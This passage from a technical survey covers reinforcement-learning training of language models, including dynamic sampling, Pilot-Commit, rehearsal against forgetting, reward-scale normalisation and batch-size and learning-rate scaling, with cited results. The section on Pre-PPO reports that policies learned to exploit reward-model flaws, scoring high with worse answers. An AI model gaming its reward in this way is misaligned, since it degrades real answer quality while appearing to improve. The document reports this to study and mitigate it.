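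Whether entropy falls or rises during a run may depend on the algorithm. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that GRPO tends toward entropy collapse, while DAPO has features that preserve entropy. The runs with runaway entropy all used DAPO. A setting that protects against one failure may well make the other more likely, so neither high nor low entropy is a safe target in itself.

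### Loss of earlier abilities

Before RLHF, a language model learns many abilities that the reward model does not measure. PPO changes parameters that all of these abilities share, and the reward does not penalize a model for getting worse at history questions while it gets better at polite conversation. The KL penalty gives partial protection because it covers only responses to the training prompts.

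Zheng and colleagues tested their Chinese model on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, and found that its scores fell after PPO. Mixing pretraining text into the updates, as InstructGPT had done, made the drop smaller because the policy had to keep predicting ordinary text. When they started PPO from a model with no supervised fine-tuning, its language ability deteriorated severely. These declines don't show up in the reward, so only separate tests of the model's earlier abilities can reveal them.

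### How the batch can worsen each cause

None of these problems begins with the choice of samples, but that choice affects how much harm they do.

Reward-model errors do more damage the harder training optimizes for high scores. Drawing many responses to each prompt and keeping only the highest-scoring one selects for the reward model's mistakes even before the first PPO update. Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence of this selection as $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the best of $n$ responses, or about 1.8 nats for 16. A narrow set of prompts increases the risk, since a single overrated pattern may then score well on almost all of them.

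The noise from spreading one score over many tokens shrinks as a batch includes more independent responses. If the batch has few responses, or many near-copies, the random changes to the probabilities of irrelevant tokens don't cancel out, and repeated gradient steps on the same batch reinforce them.

A critic suffers when prompts in the batch differ in how predictable their rewards are. Zhou and colleagues show that the expected squared size of the critic's gradient, for the part that turns its internal features into a prediction, is proportional to

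$$\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s),$$

where $R$ is the reward. The first term is the critic's real error and the second is luck. As the critic improves, luck dominates. With rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt that the policy solves half the time has a variance of 0.25, while one that it solves 95 percent of the time has a variance of 0.0475. Once the critic predicts both averages correctly, the first prompt still contributes about five times as much to this squared gradient, although there is nothing left to learn from it. In their own measurements, prompts with more variable scores did produce larger gradients, and the pattern became stronger as training went on.

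Rescaling the advantages within a batch can amplify noise in the same way. Near the end of training, most responses do about as well as expected, so the advantages are small. If their standard deviation is 0.02, dividing by it makes them 50 times as large, and the critic's errors then cause full-sized policy updates. Qi and colleagues removed this step and saw similar training rewards and better results on problems outside the training set. Their experiment used a small set of problems that the model had nearly mastered, where the effect should be strongest.

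Changes in the policy's entropy depend on which tokens receive credit. Entropy falls when the only successful responses in a batch are ones the policy already favored, and more gradient steps on that batch lower it further. It rises when rare successes receive large advantages. The effect is harder to predict when an older policy generated the responses, because tokens that were likely under that policy may now be unlikely.

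A model is most likely to lose earlier abilities during RLHF when the training prompts cover few of them. Collecting more responses to the same kind of prompt does not help, because the same abilities remain untested.

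## Choosing the prompts for an update

PPO averages the gradient over the responses in a batch, so a task's influence depends on its share of the prompts and on how large a gradient each prompt produces. Gradient size can matter more than the share of prompts. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) cites experiments by Wu and colleagues in which gradient sizes differed between tasks by a factor of up to 33, so easy tasks dominated training. At that ratio, a task with a tenth of the prompts could supply almost four fifths of the combined gradient size.

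Balancing the number of prompts is therefore a common first step, but only a first step. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes training a classifier to label prompts by the ability they require, then sampling evenly across the labels.

### Reward scales that differ between tasks

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt, so average scores can differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to answer quality. Suppose coding answers score around 3 and factual answers around 1, each varying by 0.5 either way. If PPO compares them all with an overall average of 2, even a poor coding answer gets a positive advantage and even a good factual answer gets a negative one. The policy then learns to write more like a coding answer, whatever the prompt.

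In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) found that average rewards differed between code generation and question answering, two of the 61 tasks in their preference data. A critic that has learned each task's average corrects for this difference, as does GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. Normalizing all rewards with one running average does not, and their PPO runs remained unstable when they tried it.

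Their remedy changes the reward model. The Advantage Model scores a response by how far it exceeds the reward that the current policy would expect on that prompt:

$$a(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y')\big].$$

A second network output estimates the expectation. The training loss also penalizes scores above 2.5 for preferred responses and below −2.5 for rejected ones, which keeps scores on similar scales across tasks. On a public dataset of comparisons, ranking accuracy was almost the same as an ordinary reward model's (69.4 percent, against 69.3), but the gap between predicted and actual win rates shrank from 4.7 to 3.5 percent.

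### When every response gets the same reward

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses earn the same reward. With a pass rate of $p$ and $G$ independent responses scored as right or wrong, the probability of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, use this formula to explain why so much sampling goes to waste. For eight responses it gives these values:

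| Pass rate | Chance that all eight outcomes agree |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.75 | 10% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% |

Sampling more responses makes ties rarer but takes more compute. The pass rate also depends on both the prompt and the policy, so a useful prompt can become useless as training proceeds.

Groups with mixed outcomes differ much less in value from one another. If a share $\hat p$ of the group is correct, GRPO's positive advantages add up to $G\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* that the gradient's size is roughly proportional to this sum if all correct responses push the parameters in one direction and all wrong ones push them in another. In a group of eight, the sum is 4 with four correct answers, 2.65 (about two thirds as much) with seven, and zero with eight.

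Scores from a learned reward model rarely tie, but if eight responses are about equally good, dividing by the small standard deviation of their scores turns tiny differences into advantages of ordinary size. The policy is then probably training on the reward model's noise. The Seed1.5-VL developers guarded against this by scoring several responses to each prompt in advance and dropping the prompt if the best score was too close to the average.

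A critic also reduces the problem, because it compares each response with a prediction instead of with the other responses. If the critic predicts 0.9 and all eight responses are correct, each has a total advantage of +0.1 before whitening, whereas GRPO would give each zero. The prompt still gives a weaker training signal than a harder one. With an accurate critic, the average squared advantage is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at a pass rate of 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.5.

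### Dynamic sampling

Tied groups make training noisier as well as more wasteful. In a batch of 512 prompts where half the groups tie, only 256 contribute to the update, and the number falls further as the policy improves. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic sampling to keep this number constant. This method samples 16 responses to each prompt, discards any prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing new prompts until it has a full batch of 512.

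"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" describes training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with a rule that checks the final answer. Adding dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 percent, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes. Dynamic sampling was added last, so the eight points measure its value on top of the other changes, and it may help less on its own. Training reached the same accuracy sooner despite the extra sampling, because the policy needed fewer updates and generation time depended mostly on the few longest responses.

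Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, got a less favorable result with Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, an arithmetic game with checkable answers. Dynamic sampling added more than 25 percent to the time per step, and accuracy was lower with it after about step 75. Lian suggests that it removes correct responses and leaves the policy to learn from worse ones. That explanation doesn't fit the method Yu and colleagues describe, which discards whole groups and never removes only the correct responses from a mixed group. The result is still a reason for caution with small models and narrow tasks, where the benefit of dynamic sampling may not justify the extra time.

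Filtering the prompts once, before training, takes less compute because it avoids the repeated sampling. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes keeping only the mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts that the model solved at least once but no more than 80 percent of the time. However, these pass rates go out of date as the policy learns. GRESO instead skips prompts based on their recent rewards. According to Gholipour and colleagues, it needed up to 3.35 times fewer responses with about the same accuracy.

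### Pilot-Commit

Kim and colleagues estimate each pass rate just before using it. Their method, Pilot-Commit, first samples a few responses to three times as many prompts as the update needs. It then spends the rest of the budget on the promising ones. For an update with 128 prompts and 64 responses to each, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 pilot responses to each of 384 prompts.
2. The program skips prompts with a success rate above 0.75 and defers those below 0.125 to a later pass over the data.
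3. The policy writes 48 more responses to each of 128 remaining prompts, and trains on all 64.

The limits are lopsided because prompts usually get easier during training, so a prompt that the policy rarely solves is likely to become more useful soon. A prompt that it nearly always solves is of little further use for training. To save time, the program runs the pilot for the next update alongside the main sampling for the current one, so pilot responses can be up to four updates old.

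Kim and colleagues tested the method on math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, using models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as the method to reach a target accuracy. With 16 per prompt, GRPO needed only 1 to 1.4 times as many, because the pilot used half of the responses allotted to each selected prompt.

Their 14B results also allow a rough estimate of training time. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures for responses and seconds per update.

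| Method | Responses per update | Seconds per update | Responses to reach 57.0% | Updates | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,192 | 248 | 4.10 million | 500 | 34 |
| Pilot-Commit | 12,288 | 299 | 2.15 million | 175 | 15 |
| DAPO | 24,576 | 453 | 4.92 million | 200 | 25 |

Each Pilot-Commit update takes 21 percent longer than a GRPO update, but training requires far fewer of them. DAPO generates the most responses and still finishes before GRPO, which supports the claim by Yu and colleagues that dynamic sampling doesn't necessarily lengthen training.

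The evidence that skipping prompts improves the final model is weaker. On the 1.5B model, final accuracy was similar for every upper limit from 0.625 to 1.0, and a limit of 1.0 skips no easy prompts. Removing the lower limit, or raising it to 0.375, made the results slightly worse. Skipping easy prompts therefore seems mainly to save computation. Kim and colleagues did not test learned reward models, which have no direct equivalent of a success rate.

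### Difficulty when a reward model gives the score

For preference-based RLHF, the best evidence comes from Shen, Liu and colleagues (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). They trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO. Verifiers checked the responses to some tasks, and a reward model compared the other responses with a reference answer. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the reference was the best of several responses from the supervised model.

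Adding five million new prompts to an original set of one million did not improve the results. For about 90 percent of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's response above the reference (a score above 0.5). When the researchers read these responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and exploited flaws in the reward model. The problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

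Pre-PPO selects the new prompts that scored lowest in a first run. It normalizes scores within each task domain so that it doesn't mostly pick prompts from domains with low average scores. Adding the lowest-scoring 10 percent to the original prompts raised the large model's overall score on the harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. For the smaller model, keeping 20 or 50 percent of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10 percent.

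The second change was to train on coding first, then add mathematics and finally everything else. The order was based on the type of reward, because test scores kept rising throughout training on tasks with verifiers but began to fall after about 2,100 steps on tasks without a known answer. The new order added only 0.3 points overall on the large model, although coding gained 1.2. With both changes, human evaluators' overall scores rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

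A low pass rate on a mathematics problem means that the policy seldom solves it, and GRPO learns nothing from a problem the policy never solves. A low score from a reward model also suggests that the policy has not yet found a way to exploit the reward model's errors. The two settings therefore need different filters, and a rule that keeps the hardest prompts should not be copied from one to the other. Shen, Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which very difficult examples made alignment worse under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

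### Forgetting and selective rehearsal

Even when training runs for several epochs, repeats of a prompt are many updates apart. In the summarization example, about 228 updates pass before the policy trains on the same post again. During that time, updates on other prompts can undo what it learned from that post.

Peng and colleagues tried to prevent this with selective rehearsal. Before PPO, the policy answers the training prompts. The researchers convert each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, then group similar prompts using k-means clustering. From each cluster, they keep the prompts and responses with the highest Advantage Model scores, so the examples cover many skills and contain the policy's best responses. During PPO, the policy also trains to reproduce these responses through a supervised loss with a weight of 0.01.

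The paper's introduction describes a selector that assigns some examples to PPO and others to rehearsal, but the method section gives a rule only for choosing the rehearsal examples. It adds their loss to the ordinary PPO loss, so PPO apparently still uses the full set of prompts.

The policy had 176 billion parameters and trained for 100 steps. GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the supervised model's on a main test set and on 1,704 prompts chosen to detect forgetting, and it judged some of the comparisons to be ties.

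| Training | Main set: wins / losses (%) | Forgetting set: wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 12.7 / 12.6 | 16.9 / 29.3 |
| PPO with the Advantage Model | 14.9 / 10.4 | 9.7 / 8.4 |
| The same, with selective rehearsal | 15.8 / 9.8 | 10.3 / 8.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the Advantage Model. Rehearsal reduced losses on the forgetting set by another half a percentage point, or about eight prompts. Changing the number of clusters changed the test reward by only about 0.05 points. It therefore makes sense to address reward scales before rehearsal, at least in a run this short.

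Later work found larger effects in longer runs. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on verifiable tasks, using a variant of GRPO and drawing prompts uniformly. They compared each test problem's final pass rate with its best during training. For the 8B model on mathematics, pass rates rose by an average of 28.2 points from the start to their best, then fell by 17.5. The overall accuracy curve shows only the net gain of 10.7 points.

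Researchers traced part of the forgetting to the order of the data. As the policy changes, so does the set of prompts that produce both successes and failures, so the useful training data drifts even though the full prompt set stays fixed. To isolate this effect, they ran supervised training on successful responses from GRPO runs, once in the original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task.

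Their version of rehearsal stores successes that the policy discovers during training, whereas Peng and colleagues used only responses from before PPO. It favors prompts with low recent pass rates. On the 8B model, rehearsal reduced forgetting losses from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4 to 41.3 percent, even though the policy's best pass rates during training were lower. Rehearsal also made training more stable. In the mathematics runs at learning rates of 0.000003 and 0.000006, ordinary training collapsed and a KL penalty did not reliably prevent the collapse, but training with rehearsal continued to improve.

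### Does selection change what the policy learns?

Choosing prompts by difficulty can change the goal of training. If $d(x)$ is the original distribution of prompts and the filter keeps prompt $x$ with a weight $w(x)$, the policy trains on

$$\tilde d(x) \propto w(x)\,d(x).$$

Suppose the policy already has a 95 percent success rate on 90 percent of the prompts. Filtering out prompts with a success rate above 0.75 removes nearly all of these, so the policy trains mostly on the other 10 percent. Dividing each prompt's contribution by $w(x)$ would restore the original objective, except for prompts that the filter never keeps.

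This objection mostly does not apply to DAPO's filter. The tied groups it discards have zero advantages, and DAPO has no KL term, so they would not have affected the direction of the gradient. Replacing them makes the average gradient larger and less noisy. Pilot-Commit also skips groups with mixed outcomes, which do affect the direction. With a critic or a reward model, even the prompts that DAPO would discard usually provide some training signal.

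There is also evidence that training on some prompts can narrow the policy's answers to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained with verifiable rewards gave less varied answers than the original models, even on problems the trained models had not solved. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that hard problems most extend what a model can solve, but that long training on them causes it to forget how to solve easy ones. Neither result shows that filtering prompts is worse than sampling them uniformly, which also led to forgetting in Shen, Milani and colleagues' experiments.

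Selection can sometimes preserve variety. With Pre-PPO and the new task order, Shen, Liu and colleagues measured higher entropy than the baseline on creative writing but lower entropy on mathematics and coding. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) favors batches whose prompts have pass rates near 0.5 and differ from one another. *DARE* (2026) changes how often the policy trains on easy and hard prompts, and also how it trains on them. It rewards shorter answers to easy prompts and provides a past solution as a hint in some attempts at hard ones.

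Permanently removing prompts is the riskiest form of selection because nobody will notice if the policy gets worse on them. Pilot-Commit does this when every pilot response to a prompt is correct. With 16 pilot responses, a prompt that the policy still fails once in 20 attempts has a 44 percent chance of being removed. Kim and colleagues defend the rule by noting that 81 percent of the prompts fully solved in one epoch of a GRPO run were still fully solved in the next. The policy failed at least once on the other 19 percent, although some of these failures must be due to chance. Removal cut sampling by 23 percent with almost no change in accuracy, so it may be worth the risk if the program occasionally retests a sample of the removed prompts.

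## Choosing how many responses to collect per update

The next choice after the prompts is the batch size, which is the number of responses the policy writes before each optimizer update. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient. It also makes sampling more efficient, because a GPU can write many responses at once in little more time than it takes to write a few. However, a larger batch means fewer gradient steps for the same total number of responses.

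### Gradient noise

Each response gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and most of that estimate is noise. A gradient step averages the estimates from $B$ responses. If the responses are independent and the noise in each estimate has total variance $\sigma^2$ across all parameters, the noise in the average has variance $\sigma^2/B$ and a typical size of $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. Quadrupling the number of responses therefore halves the typical noise.

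How much this helps depends on the true gradient $g$, which only an unlimited number of responses would reveal. Noise and signal are equally large at a batch size of

$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{|g|^2},$$

known as the gradient noise scale. In a much smaller batch, noise dominates and every extra response is valuable. In a much larger one, the average already points almost exactly the right way.

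McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, connected the noise scale to training time. If the learning rate is right for each batch size, the number of gradient steps needed to reach a given performance is roughly

$$K(B) = K_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right),$$

where $K_{\min}$ is the number that an enormous batch would need. $B_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size, which in this model equals a version of the noise scale. Multiplying by $B$ gives the number of responses.

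| Batch size | Gradient steps, relative to the minimum | Responses, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 × critical | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 × critical | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × critical | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 × critical | 1.1 | 11 |

When the batch is small, doubling it nearly halves the number of steps, so training needs few extra responses in total. The reduction in steps shrinks as the batch grows, and doubling a very large batch nearly doubles the total number of responses because the number of steps barely changes.

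Reinforcement learning tends to be noisy. For PPO on the five-against-five version of the video game Dota 2, McCandlish and colleagues measured a noise scale of at least 10 million, though this number doesn't carry over to language models, where batch size is counted in whole responses. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that larger batches sped up training, but less than in proportion to the added hardware. The speedup was greater for the higher of the two skill levels tested, although both were reached early in the full training run.

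*Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports a noise scale above 60,000 responses for a language model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, trained with GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers. At that noise scale, the noise in a batch of 512 responses is at least 11 times as large as the signal. Training still works because the noise points in a different direction at each step and largely cancels out over many steps, while the signal adds up.

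### Why gradient accumulation should change nothing

When a training program splits a batch into micro-batches to save memory, it adds up their gradients before changing the parameters. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) gives the reason why this gradient accumulation leaves learning unchanged. For $M$ micro-batches of $m$ responses each, the average of the averages is the overall average:

$$\frac{1}{Mm}\sum_{k=1}^{Mm} L_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{i,j}\right),$$

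where $L$ is one response's contribution to the objective. A batch of 512 gives the same gradient step in 8 micro-batches of 64 as in 128 micro-batches of 4.

The equality fails if the program calculates something for each micro-batch that it should calculate for the whole batch, such as GRPO's advantages. Suppose four responses to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Normalized over the whole group, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the first two responses and the last two are in separate micro-batches, and the program normalizes each pair separately, all four advantages are zero. *Infinite Sampling* (2025) avoids this by storing the rewards until the whole group is complete.

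Averaging over tokens can go wrong in a similar way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that accumulation can reverse the balance between short and long responses. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 900, a proper token average gives every token a weight of 1/1,000. But if each response is in its own micro-batch and the program averages within each micro-batch first, each token in the short response gets a weight of 1/200 and each token in the long one gets 1/1,800, a ratio of nine to one. Dividing by the token count of the whole batch fixes this.

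Rounding can also move probability ratios away from 1 before any gradient step. Li, Quan and colleagues found that this happened to some ratios when micro-batches had different shapes during sampling and training. Keeping the same four responses together, in the same order, made the ratios exactly 1.

Accumulating gradients over more micro-batches matters when it increases the batch size. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) recommends at least 1,024 samples per gradient step. On one task, increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 samples raised recall at 90 percent precision from 0.18 to 0.81. That gain may partly reflect more training data, because the larger batch uses eight times as many samples in the same number of steps.

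### PPO at equal numbers of responses

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage by comparing runs after equal numbers of responses. They took one gradient step per batch and used each response once. They looked for batch-size invariance, where runs with different batch sizes follow the same learning curve when plotted against the number of responses. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman introduced the idea in 2022.

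Invariance requires a new learning rate for each batch size. Li, Wang and colleagues used

$$\eta(B) = \eta_0\sqrt{\frac{B}{B_0}},$$

where $\eta_0$ is a learning rate that works at batch size $B_0$. The square root comes from the Adam optimizer, which divides the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. When noise dominates, that size is about $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$, so the average step along the true gradient is $\eta\sqrt{B}\,g/\sigma$. A run with $N$ responses takes $N/B$ steps, and its total movement along the true gradient is

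$$\frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{\eta\sqrt{B}\,g}{\sigma} = \frac{N\eta\,g}{\sigma\sqrt{B}}.$$

For a given number of responses, the policy moves the same amount at every batch size $B$ if the learning rate $\eta$ grows with $\sqrt{B}$. With a fixed learning rate, larger batches move the policy less. Raising the rate in proportion to $B$ makes larger batches move it more, which can make training unstable.

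In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested all three rules with GRPO on mathematics. They started with a learning rate of 0.000001 at 1,024 responses per update, then increased the number of responses to 8,192. Keeping the learning rate fixed slowed learning, multiplying it by eight made training unstable, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, worked best.

Li, Wang and colleagues ran their PPO experiments on an internal Tencent model that uses 3 billion of its parameters for each token, with a critic of the same active size. The training data were 13,405 mathematics, science and logic problems, with one response to each prompt in a batch. The critic trained alone for 30 steps before the policy began training, and its learning rate was always ten times the policy's. Batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 followed nearly the same learning curve, but the run with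 4,096 departed from it.

The size of the policy's gradient follows a similar pattern. When noise dominates, doubling the batch should shrink the gradient to 0.71 of its size, and it shrank at nearly that rate up to 2,048 responses. From 2,048 to 4,096, it shrank only to 0.91 of its size, so averaging over more responses was removing little of the remaining gradient.

The critic's gradient barely shrank at any batch size, so a larger batch may help the critic much less than the policy. This is possibly because a critic that lags behind a changing policy makes the same error on most responses, which averaging cannot remove. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether the critic has its own critical batch size.

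### Time to a target accuracy

A larger batch can shorten a run even if the model learns the same amount from each response. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. This reading takes most of the time when few responses are in progress, and additional responses can share it. Training gains less from a larger batch because it already processes many tokens in parallel. In the GRPO experiments of Li, Wang and colleagues, doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses made sampling take only 1.53 times as long, while the policy's training time roughly doubled, from 101 to 209 seconds.

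The total time is the number of responses needed divided by the number processed per hour. A larger batch reduces the total time if it raises processing speed by a larger factor than it raises the number of responses needed.

Li, Wang and colleagues measured both for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They trained it with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems, using eight responses per prompt, and aimed for 77 percent accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025. Every run used the same hardware. The response counts include only responses kept for training after filtering.

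| Prompts × responses | Learning rate (millionths) | Gradient steps | Responses needed | Accuracy then | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 8 | 0.71 | 200 | 102,400 | 78.8% | 13.6 |
| 128 × 8 | 1.00 | 120 | 122,880 | 77.5% | 11.9 |
| 256 × 8 | 1.41 | 60 | 122,880 | 76.7% | 9.5 |
| 512 × 8 | 2.00 | 30 | 122,880 | 78.6% | 8.8 |
| 1,024 × 8 | 2.83 | 15 | 122,880 | 77.2% | 8.4 |
| 2,048 × 8 | 4.00 | 12 | 196,610 | 79.6% | 14.7 |
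| 4,096 × 8 | 5.66 | 6 | 196,610 | 78.0% | 14.0 |
| 256 × 8, rate not raised | 1.00 | 100 | 204,800 | 77.4% | 16.9 |

The fastest run used 8,192 responses per step and took 29 percent less time than the run with 1,024. At 16,384 responses the advantage disappeared, because the policy needed 60 percent more responses. The run in the last row doubled the batch without changing the learning rate. It processed responses 17 percent faster than the 128-prompt run but needed 67 percent more of them, so it took 42 percent longer.

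Li, Wang and colleagues tested accuracy only at intervals, so the identical response counts are less exact than they look. The 256-prompt run with the higher learning rate was still just under the target at 122,880 responses and may have needed up to a third more. For the run with the fixed rate, the penalty is between 50 and 67 percent. The table is good evidence that the learning rate must change with the batch size, but it can't rule out a moderate loss of efficiency in the range where the curves seem to coincide.

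Suppose the PPO run moves from 256 to 1,024 responses per batch and trains on 102,400 responses in total. This example uses the collection times that Li, Wang and colleagues measured.

| | 256 responses | 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.00000071 | 0.00000141 |
| Critic learning rate | 0.0000071 | 0.0000141 |
| Gradient steps | 400 | 100 |
| Typical gradient noise | 1 | 0.5 |
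| Collection time per batch | 39 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Collection time in total | 4.3 hours | 1.9 hours |

The batch is four times as large, so the learning rate doubles and the number of steps falls to a quarter. Collection becomes 2.29 times as fast. The whole run speeds up by less because training time per response hardly changes. If training takes three hours and the two stages run one after the other, the total falls from 7.3 to 4.9 hours.

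### Several gradient steps per batch

The PPO setups compared earlier take between 4 and 64 gradient steps on each batch, so a one-step experiment isn't enough to determine how large their batches should be. Li, Quan and colleagues used eight steps and the same square-root rule, with batches of 512 to 8,192 responses. Learning was now clearly slower with larger batches. To reach 15 percent accuracy, training with batches of 4,096 took more responses than training with batches of 512: 40 percent more at their lowest learning rate, 72 percent more at five times that rate, and 134 percent more at ten times.

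Some of this penalty remained (43 percent at the lowest rate and 23 percent at the middle one) when they took only one step per batch. This seems to contradict the invariance that Li, Wang and colleagues found, but the accuracy tests may have been too infrequent to detect a penalty of this size. The two studies also differ in model and learning rate.

The explanation that Li, Quan and colleagues offer is curvature. A gradient describes the best direction only near the current parameters. The square-root rule makes a large batch cover the same distance in fewer, longer steps, and on a long step the direction goes out of date before the step ends. Their model gives the number of responses needed as

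$$N(B) = N_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B^*}\right),$$

where $B^*$ plays the role of a critical batch size. Fitted to the experiments with eight steps per batch, $B^*$ fell from about 9,300 responses at the lowest learning rate to 4,000 at the middle one and 1,900 at the highest. At 4,000, a batch of 512 costs 13 percent more responses than the minimum and a batch of 4,096 costs about twice the minimum. All three values are far below the measured noise scale of more than 60,000. An engineer who follows the square-root rule can therefore hit a limit long before the gradient stops being noisy, and a higher learning rate brings that limit closer.

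Larger batches made the runs more stable. At the middle learning rate, runs with 512 responses per update learned faster than runs with 4,096, but their accuracy then declined. With 512 responses, two seeds finished at 22.9 and 4.8 percent, while the runs with 4,096 averaged 25.4 percent.

Clipping accounts for much of this difference. When Li, Quan and colleagues switched it off at the highest learning rate, training collapsed after 56 to 80 gradient steps with a batch of 4,096 and after 648 with a batch of 512. Both batch sizes had used a similar amount of data by then, between 30,000 and 50,000 responses. With clipping, training lasted about twice as long with the small batch and did not collapse with the large one within the budget of 98,304 responses. The large batch produces larger steps, so more of its tokens reach the clipping limits.

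They suggest that a run without clipping fails once the policy has drifted a certain distance in a consistent direction, which would make the number of responses before failure proportional to $\sqrt{b}/\eta$, where $b$ is the number of responses in one gradient step. In 14 of the 18 runs that failed, the number of responses before failure was within a factor of 1.5 of this formula's prediction. Single runs are much less predictable. Two runs that differed only in their seed lost half their accuracy after 86,000 and 26,000 responses.

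Increasing the batch size partway through a run can give both benefits. Li, Quan and colleagues started with 512 responses per batch and switched to 4,096 or 8,192 after about 25,000 responses. This worked nearly as well as the best fixed batch size, 1,536. Switching at any point between 25,000 and 74,000 responses worked about equally well.

Much larger experiments show the same trade-off between early speed and final performance. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics with verifiable rewards and found that smaller batches performed better at first but larger ones reached a higher ceiling. With small batches, accuracy on outside benchmarks stopped improving while accuracy on problems similar to the training data continued to rise. Moving to 2,048 prompts per batch also stabilized their largest run.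 A smaller batch can therefore suit a short run better than a long one.

### More prompts or more responses to each

A batch of 1,024 responses can come from 1,024 prompts or from 16 prompts with 64 responses each. The responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so they average out less noise. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the gradient noise of two responses to the same prompt, and $G$ is the number of responses per prompt, the noise in the average has variance

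$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\,\big(1 + (G-1)\rho\big).$$

At a correlation of 0.01, collecting 16 responses per prompt multiplies the variance by 1.15, and collecting 64 multiplies it by 1.63. At a correlation of 0.1, the factors are 2.5 and 7.3. This favors using many prompts with few responses each, at least for PPO with a critic. In GRPO, however, a larger group also gives a better estimate of the average reward and fewer ties.

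Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters how a fixed total of responses is divided among prompts in GRPO. They compared 128 prompts with 8 responses each against 64 with 16, and 256 with 8 against 128 with 16. The learning curves and gradient sizes were similar within each pair, so the relevant batch size was the total number of responses. Khatri and colleagues also found that, at a fixed total, using 8, 16, 24 or 32 responses per prompt made little difference.

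Over a wider range of group sizes, the best number of responses per prompt does depend on the total number of responses. Cheng and colleagues used up to 2,048 responses per prompt in GRPO runs on mathematics, with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They varied the number of prompts, responses per prompt and gradient steps, and looked for the best result at each total number of responses. Small groups were best for short runs. As the total grew, the best group size rose and then leveled off, at about 512 on problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60 percent of the time. It leveled off earlier on hard problems, because a large group uses many responses on problems that the policy still can't solve.

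On the easier problems, large groups mainly helped the policy solve a problem on every attempt. On hard ones, they increased the number of problems it solved at least once in four attempts. Cheng and colleagues also found that large groups spread progress more evenly, whereas small groups left more problems unsolved as the policy improved on others. Changing the number of prompts moved the validation reward on the easier problems by only 1.9 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for group size. On hard problems the two effects were similar, at 2.2 and 3.1 percent, and too few prompts made training unstable.

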